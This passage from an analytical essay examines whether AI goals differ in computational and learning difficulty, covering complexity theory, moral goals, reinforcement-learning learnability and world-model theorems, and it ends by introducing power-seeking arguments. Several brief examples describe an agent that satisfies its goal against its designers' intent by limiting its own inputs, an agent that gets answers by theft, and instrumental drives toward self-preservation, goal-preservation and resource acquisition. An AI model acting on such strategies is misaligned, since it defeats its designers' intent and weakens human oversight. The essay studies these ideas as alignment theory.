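*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, rebuts a similar argument. The writer Ramez Naam had argued that AI could not suddenly far surpass people because interesting problems become much harder as they grow. Naam's argument would apply to any AI, whatever its goals, so it gives no reason to think some goals are harder to pursue than others. Many of Gwern's replies nevertheless also apply to arguments about the difficulty of particular goals.

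### Worst cases and typical cases

A proof that route planning is NP-hard shows how to convert any 3-SAT formula into a map, and the resulting maps look nothing like the maps a courier uses. Real places lie on a surface, where two neighbours of the same town are also close to each other, and a program can use this structure to rule out most routes without trying them. Gwern notes that programs have solved travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities, although the number of possible orders has more than 386,000 digits.

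The same is true of SAT, the version of 3-SAT whose conditions can have any length. Planning programs often translate their problems into SAT, and one solver dealt with an airport problem that had 417,476 variables and 92.9 million conditions. In formulas like this, fixing one variable usually forces the values of many others, so the solver has few choices to make.

The difficulty of a particular problem also depends on the method used to solve it. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a formula that describes putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no two sharing. Anyone who can count can see that this is impossible. The SAT solvers he describes try one arrangement after another, and theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time on such formulas. A cleverer agent might spot a similar pattern in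 a problem that looks hopeless to us.

An agent with enemies can't rely on getting typical cases. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, is usually faster than merge sort, but on the worst lists its running time grows with the square of their length. An attacker can bring a server that uses quicksort to a halt by sending it such lists.

### Near misses and detours

By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. An agent that simply prefers shorter tours would gain almost nothing from finding the shortest. But the approximation thresholds in the previous section rule out such guarantees for some goals, and an agent with an all-or-nothing goal gets nothing from a solution that falls just short.

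Agents can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its position. Gwern quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control."

Switching to an easier problem is more useful for instrumental goals than for terminal ones. A paperclip maker that faces an NP-hard scheduling problem can buy a spare machine so that almost any schedule will do, because it only wants the schedule in order to make clips. An agent whose terminal goal is to find the shortest tour of a fixed list of cities can't switch to an easier list. But many terminal goals don't specify which problems the agent must solve. If the agent wants every tour it plans to be the shortest possible, it can fully achieve that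 goal by arranging to receive only lists of three cities, even if its designers intended something else.

### Doing badly at a goal and being weak

Complexity limits people as well as machines. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could take over the world without solving NP-complete problems in polynomial time, since they would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us. Small advantages also add up. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, had peaked at about 2882. Under the rating formula, Komodo would be expected to score 94 per cent of the points against him. If we ignore draws, it would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time, even though perfect chess is far beyond both players.

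When two AI systems compete for money, energy and chips, an intractable goal is no handicap, as the hash agent showed. An agent with such a goal could even be better at keeping resources. Suppose two agents can each repeatedly bet any share of their wealth, with a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. A paperclip agent whose utility is proportional to its wealth should stake everything every time, since that gives the highest expected number of clips. After ten bets it has a 99.4 per cent chance of being broke. The hash agent that counts leading zeros gains about one zero each time its wealth doubles, so it should maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. It therefore stakes 20 per cent each time, and its wealth grows by about 2 per cent per bet in the long run. This advantage comes from the shape of its utility function rather than the hardness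 of hashing, since a hash agent that counts only all-zero hashes would bet as recklessly as the paperclip agent.

So even when a goal is hopeless, an agent's poor performance at it doesn't show that the agent is less capable. The earlier premises, though, are probably true for some goals.

### Goals that are hard by design

Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, because a code that is secure only for the best-chosen keys is useless. Their basic tool is the *one-way function*. It is easy to compute, but no efficient method can reverse it on more than a negligible share of typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Aaronson notes that the school method multiplies two $n$-digit numbers in about $n^2$ steps, while the fastest known way to factor an $n$-digit number on an ordinary computer takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps.

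An agent might want to factor as many numbers as possible from a given list, each the product of two random 300-digit primes. The typical number on this list is hard to factor, a nearly right answer is worthless, and the agent can't replace the list with an easier one. This example is the best reply to Gwern's argument, at least on whether the agent can achieve its goal.

The factoring agent could get the primes without computing them, because whoever made the list once had them and may still have them. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency gets round encryption without any mathematical breakthrough, by planting bugs in computers while they are being shipped, stealing private keys or demanding them with legal orders. An agent that is good at theft could therefore do well at factoring. The hash agent can't do the same, because nobody is known to have a file whose SHA-512 hash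 is all zeros.

All this hardness rests on assumptions that nobody has proved. Factoring could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP, since no one has shown that it is NP-hard, and a large quantum computer could do it in polynomial time with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but the reverse might not hold. Even if P ≠ NP, the hard cases of NP-hard problems might be so rare that nobody could find them. Or people might be able to find hard problems but never ones whose answers they already knew, which is what cryptographers need. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 show that some problems cryptographers relied on are easier than they had thought.

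### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was another such assumption. It held that there is some constant $c > 0$ for which every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables. Two AI systems refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* came from an internal Claude model, which found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's method, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, handles a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ conditions in time

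$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

where each $O$ hides a constant factor. The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, so the method eventually beats $2^{cn}$ for every $c$. But it approaches zero extremely slowly. Even if the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, with logarithms to base 2, a formula with a million variables would still take about $2^{967{,}000}$ steps.

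The actual method is even less useful. As Szeider calculated, it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer, and the simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper does so on every input with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The method also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables, so it doesn't help an agent that plans delivery routes.

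The refutation matters more to people who prove theorems about agents, because many of them assumed the hypothesis. A theorem of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem takes exponential time" is still valid, but it no longer gives a reason to believe its conclusion. Computational Complexity points out that the conclusion may still be true.

One such theorem concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the best total reward obtainable from any state is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of that state, so the learner only has to find the weights. Algorithms existed that could do this with a modest amount of experience, but it was an open question how much computation the learner would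 need to make use of that experience.

The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula in the environment. Each state contains an assignment of true or false to every variable, and the learner does best by changing the wrong values until the formula is satisfied. If it runs out of time, its chance of receiving a reward is exponentially small, so rewards almost never help it find the right values. The difficulty depends on noise in the rewards. If every reward is deterministic, the learner needs only about $dH$ steps of computation, where $H$ is the maximum length of an episode.

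Kane and colleagues proved that, with three actions and noisy rewards, the computation needed to find a good policy grows exponentially in roughly the fourth root of the smaller of $d$ and $H$. They assumed the *randomised* Exponential Time Hypothesis, which extends the original claim to randomised algorithms that sometimes err. Deterministic algorithms are a special case of randomised ones, so the October algorithms refute this version too.

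An earlier theorem that they build on still rules out any polynomial-time method for the same kind of problem, even with two actions, unless NP = RP, which few researchers expect. (RP is the class of yes-or-no questions that randomized algorithms can answer in polynomial time, with a limited chance of missing a "yes".) So the learning problem is still intractable in the usual sense, but we no longer have the same reason to think it takes exponential time.

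A weaker assumption could probably recover much of the exponential bound. OpenAI's method reduces the exponent by a factor of only about $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$, so 3-SAT may still take at least $2^{n/(\log n)^k}$ steps for some constant $k$. Kane and colleagues' bound already omits factors of that size, so their construction should give nearly the same result under this assumption.

Karimi and Tan (2025) prove one theorem of each kind in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*. Their learner has to do almost as well as the best policy in a given set. If the set contains *greedy* policies, which always take the action with the highest score, the problem is NP-hard, and that result is unaffected. If the set contains *softmax* policies, which choose at random but favour actions with higher scores, they proved an exponential lower bound, but the proof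 relied on the randomised hypothesis.

All these theorems are about worst cases. Even before October, they gave little indication of how well a learner would do in an environment that wasn't constructed from a 3-SAT formula.

### Moral goals

Moral goals are a good test of the argument because people want to give them to machines. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) surveyed the computational problems that the main ethical theories pose and concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible.

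He starts with consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and generously assumes that the agent can look up the value of any outcome. Choosing the best of $n$ actions then takes about $n$ steps. If the agent can combine actions, it has $2^n - 1$ combinations to compare, and many more if order matters. Four actions give 15 combinations or 64 ordered plans, while twenty give about a million combinations or $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ ordered plans. Without the look-up, the agent also has to predict outcomes, which is NP-hard in general even if approximate probabilities are enough.

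Deontology, which judges actions by rules or duties, seems to require much less computation. Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues compared how hard it is to check whether a given plan is permissible under different ethical theories. For a simple deontological theory, the time grows in proportion to the length of the input, because one can go through the plan and look for forbidden actions. Under utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, one has to know whether some other plan would have turned out better. That check is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

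Checking a plan is easier than finding one, and an agent with a duty to rescue someone has to find one. Planning is PSPACE-complete in general, even for an agent that follows deontological rules. Prohibitions are easy mainly because an agent can obey them by doing nothing, as Stenseke observes of a machine told not to harm others. He argues that the common claim that deontology is computationally simpler is false in many cases. A table that lists the right action for every situation is quick to use, but somebody has to fill it in, and a rule such as "treat others as they would like" requires knowledge of what everyone would like. With two possible actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people, the agent has 80 billion checks to make. A computer could make them quickly, but finding out everyone's preferences would be hard.

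Stenseke mostly considers exact solutions, partly because, he argues, anyone who accepts an approximation has to justify how far it can fall short of the best outcome. That is difficult for a moral philosopher, but less so for an agent whose utility function already determines how much each shortfall matters.

Some consequentialist problems become much easier if an approximate solution is enough. The exponential number of combinations is a serious obstacle only if their values follow no pattern. Suppose a charity can open ten clinics and has a hundred possible sites, which gives about 17 trillion combinations. If each new clinic helps less when others are already open, the charity can choose the most useful site first, then the most useful addition to it, and so on, which takes 955 evaluations. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that this method always achieves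 at least 63 per cent of the greatest possible benefit.

Other problems are hard even to approximate. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children, where each child's behaviour keeps changing whether or not anyone is watching. This is an example of the *restless bandit* problem. In its general form, even deciding whether the best policy earns any reward is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient method can guarantee a fixed share of the best result unless P = PSPACE. Guarantees become possible if the limit on babysitters only has to hold on average, but this again changes the problem.

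An absolute duty can be harder to pursue than a consequentialist goal because partial success doesn't satisfy it. Suppose a host is deciding whom to invite to dinner and has promised each of many friends that at least one of three things will happen, such as Ann coming, Bob staying away or Carol coming. A host with an absolute duty to keep every promise has to solve 3-SAT. A consequentialist host who wants to keep as many as possible can toss a coin for each guest and, like the clause agent, keep seven-eighths of the promises on average. Finding the best guest list is still as hard for the consequentialist as keeping every promise is for the host with the absolute duty.

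A consequentialist goal isn't harder in general than a rule-based one, because a consequentialist can use any quick procedure for obeying rules whenever it leads to better results than calculation would. Many consequentialist philosophers recommend this. An agent that cares about the rules themselves can't switch to calculating outcomes in the same way, because a good outcome doesn't excuse breaking a rule.

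## Goals that are hard to learn to achieve from experience

An agent can know exactly what it wants and have all the computing power it could use, but still fail because it doesn't know how its world works. It has to learn that by trial and error. Some goals require far more trial and error than others, and for a large class of goals, nobody can say in advance how much would be enough.

Theorists usually study this with an MDP in which the agent knows the states, the actions and its goal, but not the transition probabilities. The agent first practises. At each step it either takes an action and sees where it ends up, or goes back to the start. After some number of steps it commits to a policy. The *sample complexity* of a goal is the number of practice steps the agent needs before its policy is reliably close to the best possible one.

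A policy is "reliably close" to the best, or "probably approximately correct" (PAC), if its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best score with probability at least $1-\delta$. We allow a failure probability of up to $\delta$ because an unlucky agent may see nothing useful however long it practises. A goal is *PAC-learnable* if, for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, we can name an amount of practice that is enough in every world with a given number of states and actions. This amount can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

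### Goals without a deadline

Engineers sometimes write goals for machines in *linear temporal logic*, which adds words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary statements about the state of the world. For example, the goal of keeping a pole balanced on a moving cart is "always upright", and the goal of driving a weak car up a steep hill is "eventually at the top". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such a goal is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has achieved it. "Reach the top within 50 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the top" doesn't, because an agent that hasn't reached the top after a billion steps may still reach it on the next one.

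Their proof for "eventually reach h" uses two worlds. In both, the agent starts in a room, g, with two buttons. In one world, each press of the left button has a small probability $p$ of moving the agent to h, and each press of the right button has the same probability of moving it to q. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. Otherwise a press does nothing, and the agent can leave h or q only by restarting during practice. An agent that knows which world it is in can keep pressing the correct button and is certain to reach h eventually. An agent that keeps pressing the wrong button will certainly end up in q.

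Suppose $p$ is 0.00001 and the agent practises for 10,000 presses. The probability that it ever leaves the room is $1-(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, or about 9.5 per cent. If it never leaves, it has seen the same things it would have seen in the other world, so it can only guess. In at least one of the two worlds, then, its chance of ending up with a good policy is no better than about 55 per cent. It also cannot put off the decision and learn while pursuing its goal, because the first informative press takes it to h or q permanently.

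To be 90 per cent reliable in both worlds, the agent needs at least $\log(2\delta)/\log(1-p)$ presses with $\delta = 0.1$, which is about 161,000. If $p$ is a thousand times smaller, it needs at least 161 million. These worlds all have three states and two actions, however small $p$ is, so no number of presses fixed in advance is enough for all of them.

The same two worlds work for "never enter q". For any other goal where no fixed number of steps is always enough to determine success, Yang and colleagues show that the agent can go round some loop any number of times without determining whether it succeeds. They replace the room with this loop and put an ending that achieves the goal behind one button and an ending that fails it behind the other.

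A deadline removes the difficulty. Suppose the agent wants to reach h within 1,000 steps and will accept a policy whose chance of success is within 5 percentage points of the best. With $p = 0.00001$, even the correct button has only a 1 per cent chance of reaching h in time, so either button is acceptable. The choice matters only if $p$ is above roughly 0.00005, and in every such case about 31,000 practice presses are enough for the agent to choose the correct button with 90 per cent reliability.

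After the same practice, the agent with the deadline knows exactly as much about the buttons as the agent without one. It does better by its own standard only because very rare events are unimportant to its goal. The theorem therefore shows that goals differ in how much an agent can fail to learn and still do well by them.

It is also a worst-case result. Many real worlds contain no crucial event that happens only once in 100,000 tries, and an agent there may learn an "eventually" goal quickly, though it would have no guarantee that it had. When Yang and colleagues ran several published learning algorithms on the two-button worlds, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, the practice needed for 90 per cent reliability rose steeply as $p$ fell.

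### Discounting and continuity

Most work on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by *discounting*, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) explains that this is equivalent, on average, to a world that has a fixed chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent plans as if the world will last about 100 steps. With a reward of 1 for reaching h and $p = 0.00001$, the correct button is then worth about 0.001 and the wrong one is worth nothing, so an agent that tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 can press either.

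But discounting changes the goal. Suppose one route to h takes a single step and works half the time, while another takes 100 steps and always works. An agent that wants to reach h eventually should take the long route. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the short route is worth 0.495 and the long one only 0.366, so a discounting agent takes the short one. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 would fix this example, but a longer route would bring the problem back. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Rajeev Alur and colleagues that no translation of "eventually" goals into discounted rewards preserves even the nearly best policies when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities.

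*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a more general condition for learnability, which applies to any rule that scores whole histories. The rule is *uniformly continuous* if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two histories with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Every uniformly continuous goal is PAC-learnable. Discounted reward qualifies because rewards far in the future add little to the total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the total can reach 100, and the first 917 steps determine it to within 0.01. "Eventually reach h" fails the condition because two histories can match for any number of steps and still score 0 and 1, if only one of them reaches h later.

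The proof cuts the goal off after $H$ steps and applies an existing learning algorithm to the shortened problem. To handle any scoring rule, it treats each possible history as a separate state. With three states, two actions and 917 steps, there are about $6^{917}$ histories, so "PAC-learnable" in this sense only means some finite amount of practice is enough. Far faster methods exist for discounted reward itself.

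The condition is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues built a learnable goal that violates it, though they knew of no other in earlier work. They also used the condition to show that several popular substitutes for temporal-logic goals are learnable, even when the original goals are not. These substitutes have adjustable settings, and as the settings approach a limit, the best policy for the substitute becomes the best policy for the original goal.

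### What an agent can do if it knows more

The two-button example depends on the agent not knowing how small $p$ might be. If the agent knows the smallest transition probability in its world, or some other fact that rules out arbitrarily rare events, it can learn to achieve goals without deadlines to any chosen accuracy and confidence.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, give a learning algorithm that depends on how long an agent's long-run behaviour takes to become visible. Any agent that follows a fixed policy eventually stays within a set of states, each of which it keeps revisiting for ever. The *recurrence time* is the number of steps within which the agent has very probably visited every state in such a set twice. Given an upper limit on this time, the algorithm needs an amount of practice that grows only polynomially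 with that limit and with the size of the world. In the two-button worlds with $p = 0.00001$, the recurrence time at 90 per cent probability is about 230,000 steps. An agent that knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper limit using their formula, but the result is very loose, at about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ steps for the same worlds.

An agent can also set a deadline using the average length of the journeys that reach the target. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), which deals with two learners who have opposite aims, shows that if this average is $L$, a deadline of $2(L+1)/\varepsilon$ steps changes the chance of success by at most $\varepsilon/2$. For the buttons, $L$ is 100,000, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ a deadline of about two million steps changes the chance of success by at most 0.05.

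The kind of goal still matters when the agent has this sort of knowledge. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) consider an agent that can test any action in any state, and compare reaching a target once with returning to it forever. Let $B$ be an upper limit on how long the agent takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. If the agent can't leave the target after entering it, reaching it takes about $B/\varepsilon^2$ tests of each action in each state, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Returning forever takes about $1/p + B/\varepsilon^2$, where $p$ is a lower limit on certain transition probabilities, and they prove that no method can avoid the $1/p$ term.

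Two circular bus routes illustrate the reason. One passes the target once in every 100,000 rounds on average, and the other never does. A passenger who wants to maximise the share of time spent at the target loses almost nothing by taking the wrong bus, but one who wants to keep returning for ever fails completely, and has to watch about 100,000 rounds to tell the buses apart. If $B$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives about 1,000 tests for reaching a target once and 101,000 for returning to one for ever.

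An agent that knows none of these facts can guess. Palasamudram and colleagues have it work in stages. In stage $k$ it assumes that no transition has a probability below $1/2^k$, practises enough to find a nearly optimal policy if that is true, and then moves on to the next stage. If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.00001, the guesses are low enough from stage 17 onwards. The agent also halves its permitted error and its permitted chance of failure at each stage. The failure chances add up to a finite total, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Since there are only finitely many simple policies, a small enough permitted error rules out all but the optimal ones. From some stage on, every policy the agent produces is therefore optimal. But that stage depends on probabilities the agent doesn't know, so it can't tell whether it has reached it. "Eventually" goals are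 learnable in this weaker sense.

### Goals that rarely give feedback

A goal with a short deadline can still be hard to learn to achieve if the agent gets no feedback on its progress along the way. The twenty-turn lock described earlier is an example. If each step has four possible turns instead of two, there are $4^{20}$ sequences, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$, and an agent that tries a thousand a second will need about 17 years on average to find the right one.

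Now suppose the lock has a dial that shows a new symbol after each correct turn, but goes blank after a wrong one and stays blank until the agent resets it. The agent doesn't know what the symbols mean, and it still gets a reward only when the lock opens.

If the agent turns the lock at random, it does no better than before, because each attempt still has one chance in $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ of success. But it can keep a record of where each turn led, go back to the latest symbol it has seen, and try a new turn there. Each failed attempt then rules out one wrong turn at one symbol. There are only 60 wrong turns, so the agent needs at most 61 attempts to open the lock, and about 31 on average. A lock with 40 turns has about $10^{24}$ sequences, but the same method opens it in at most 121 attempts.

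So rare rewards don't make a goal hard to learn by themselves, provided that the agent can tell states apart and explores systematically. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, note that nearly all the standard algorithms in practical use at the time explored by adding randomness to their actions, and therefore needed enormous amounts of experience. Systematic methods had long been available for small worlds. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, attempts of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the best of them need about

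$$\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts to learn any one known goal, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The lock takes far fewer because its turns always have the same effect, while the formula has to cover worlds where the agent must estimate probabilities.

The formula doesn't help with the lock without a dial. The agent could treat each possible sequence of past turns as a separate state, but then $S$ is more than a trillion. Two locks with the same combination and reward can therefore differ enormously in difficulty because of what the agent can observe, which depends on the world rather than the goal.

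### Extra rewards along the way

A trainer who knows the combination could give the agent a point for each correct turn. Adding rewards like this to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*, and doing it carelessly changes the goal. If the agent lost nothing for undoing a correct turn, it might turn the lock back and forth forever to collect more points.

*Potential-based* shaping avoids this. The trainer assigns each state a number, its potential, and adds to every reward the new state's potential minus the old state's. An agent gains reward by moving to a state with higher potential and loses the same amount by moving back, so any loop that returns to its starting state adds nothing. Over a whole run, the additions total the last state's potential minus the first's, so every policy keeps the same long-run average reward.

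Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, worked out how much shaping can help a systematic learner. They measure learning by *regret*, the reward an agent misses by not starting with the best policy. Earlier limits on regret depended on the world's *diameter*, the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to get between. The diameter doesn't depend on rewards, so a goal that gives the maximum reward at every step, and leaves nothing to learn, had the same limit as any other goal in the same world.

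Dai and Walter measured journeys between states by missed rewards instead of steps. The *expected hitting cost* of a journey is the total amount by which rewards along the way are expected to fall short of the maximum, on the route that minimizes this total. The largest value for any two states, $\kappa$, replaces the diameter. The amount of practice their formula guarantees to be enough grows with $\kappa^2$. Because $\kappa$ depends on the rewards, two goals in the same world can have very different guarantees.

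In their example, the agent gets a reward of 0.89 per step in one state and 0.90 in the other, where the maximum is 1. At each step it can stay or try to switch, and its immediate reward is the same either way. A try succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so switching takes 20 steps on average and the diameter is 20. The agent loses the most reward when switching from the worse state to the better one, falling short of the maximum by 0.11 per step for an average of 20 steps, so $\kappa$ is 2.2. If the trainer gives the better state a potential of 0.1, trying to leave the worse state gives an average reward of 0.895, compared with 0.89 for staying. In the better state, staying gives the higher reward. The immediate rewards now favour the right action in both states, but $\kappa$ only falls to 2.1.

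Dai and Walter proved that, in a large class of worlds, potential-based shaping can at most halve or double $\kappa$. Any change that makes the outward journey easier makes the return journey harder by the same amount. The total difficulty of the round trip stays fixed, and the harder leg always accounts for at least half of it. Halving $\kappa$ cuts the amount of practice guaranteed to be enough to a quarter. That reduction is useful but tiny compared with the gap between a trillion attempts and 61.

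Shaping may help other learners much more, as they acknowledge. An agent that explores the lock at random would learn far faster if it got a point for each correct turn, because it could learn one turn at a time. The systematic explorer can already do that by watching the dial. Shaping also doesn't change the agent's preferences between policies, so how often an agent gets feedback depends partly on how someone has written its goal down. "Open the lock" is the same terminal goal whether it comes with one reward or twenty.

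### One exploration for every goal

The best evidence that learning doesn't favour particular goals comes from agents that explore before they have a goal. Jin and colleagues split learning into two phases. In the first, the agent explores its environment without any reward. In the second, it receives a reward function, which may be chosen to make its task as hard as possible, and must find a good policy using only the data it has already collected.

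For each state and each step, the method sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses an existing algorithm to learn a policy that gets there as often as possible. The agent then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it, and records what happens. From these records it estimates the transition probabilities for every state except those that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, which contribute almost nothing to the total reward. It can then use the estimates to plan for any reward function it receives.

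When $\varepsilon$ is small, the agent can produce a nearly best policy for every possible reward function after about $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can do this with fewer than about $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. This minimum is $S$ times the number needed to prepare for one known reward, and their own method needs up to $H^3$ times the minimum. In a world with 22 states, such as the lock with a dial, an agent preparing for every goal needs at least 22 times as much experience in the worst case as one that knows its goal. If the agent would otherwise learn each goal from scratch, preparing for all of them at once could take less experience in total after a few dozen goals, or after many more with their method's extra factor.

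This limits how much harder one goal can be to learn than another. Some reward functions need no practice, such as one that gives the same reward whatever happens. But in a small world with a fixed number of steps, no reward function can need more practice than the general preparation. Once the agent has its table of probabilities, it can also plan quickly by working backwards from the last step.

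The ceiling is low only if $S$ is small. A world that contains a 3-SAT puzzle with $n$ variables has at least $2^n$ states, so a ceiling that grows with $S^2$ grows at least exponentially with $n$. Learners in large worlds have to generalise from states they have seen to states they haven't, and knowing the goal in advance may then matter a great deal. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) describes a proof that if the agent can assume only that the value of its best actions is a weighted sum of known features, exploration without a reward takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $H$. In the similar setting that Kane and colleagues studied, an agent guided by rewards needs only a modest amount of experience. According to the 2021 paper, the proof is too pessimistic for worlds with more structure, in which the transition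 probabilities themselves follow a simple pattern.

### What an agent that can pursue many goals must know

Jin and colleagues' agent learns how its world works and can then pursue any goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something close to the converse, that an agent good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned how its world works, even if nobody designed it to.

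They consider an agent that takes a goal as an input and chooses actions to suit it. The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach the store room, then press the lever, then be in the yard on the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal, $n$, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance by at most a fraction $f$. From the agent's choices alone, one can then work out every transition probability $P$ in its world with an error of at most

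$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}.$$

Suppose we want to know how often a lever opens a door. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways: press a green button and then have the door open on at most 30 of the next 100 pulls, or press a red button and then have it open on more than 30. A competent agent will press the button with the better odds. We repeat this with 31, 32 and so on until the agent switches from red to green. If it switches at about 40, the door opens on roughly 40 per cent of pulls. Longer sequences of pulls give a finer estimate, so the accuracy depends on the depth of the goals the agent can handle.

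For a transition that happens half the time, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | Agent falls short by up to 10% | Agent falls short by up to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

An error limit of 0.71 rules nothing out, because an estimate of a probability of one half can't be off by more than 0.5. But even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must have an accurate model if it can maintain that level on very deep goals. Making the model ten times as accurate requires goals a hundred times as deep.

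Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.00001, an agent that falls short by up to 10 per cent on goals of depth 1,001 could have an estimate of that probability that is off by 0.00015, 15 times the true value. The agent can be very competent without knowing that the transition exists. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out traps like h and q in the two-button worlds.

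Agents that care only about the next step need no such model. They have to know which action is most likely to lead to each target, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind give no information about the size of any transition probability.

The idea was also tested on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The model recovered from the agents' choices was still accurate on average, and it improved with depth at about the rate in the formula.

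In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of the world and to agents that choose actions at random. For the theorem to apply, random agents must achieve more than half the best possible chance of success, because an agent that tosses a coin between the green and red buttons gets half without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough, each with only two ways to succeed, and that the error can shrink almost in proportion to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

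How much this result matters depends on what counts as having a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues claim only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent consults it when planning. If the agent or its designers can extract that information, they can use it to plan for goals the agent never practised, within the limits set by the model's accuracy and the difficulty of planning. This supports the orthogonality thesis because it suggests that broad competence carries over to new goals.

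The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that is good at only one thing. In the earlier workshop example, ordering wire works 90 per cent of the time. An agent that wants the shop to stand empty only has to use up the wire and stop ordering. It can pursue its goal perfectly without ever finding out how reliable the supplier is, while an agent that wants paperclips will learn this in its first few weeks. The content of a terminal goal can therefore affect how much an agent has reason to learn. But the empty-shop agent could learn about the supplier as easily as the paperclip agent, and it would have a reason to learn if someone offered to keep the shop empty for longer in return for a thousand paperclips.

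## What the power-seeking theorems say about different goals

The empty-shop agent has no use for a second workshop or for facts about its supplier, whereas the paperclip agent could use both. Most goals seem to resemble the paperclip agent's in this respect. According to Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, certain instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Most of these are forms of power, meaning the ability to bring about more of the things one might want.

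Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. Their theorems compare huge numbers of goals in the same world, so one might expect them to reveal goals that put an agent at a disadvantage.

### One room or three

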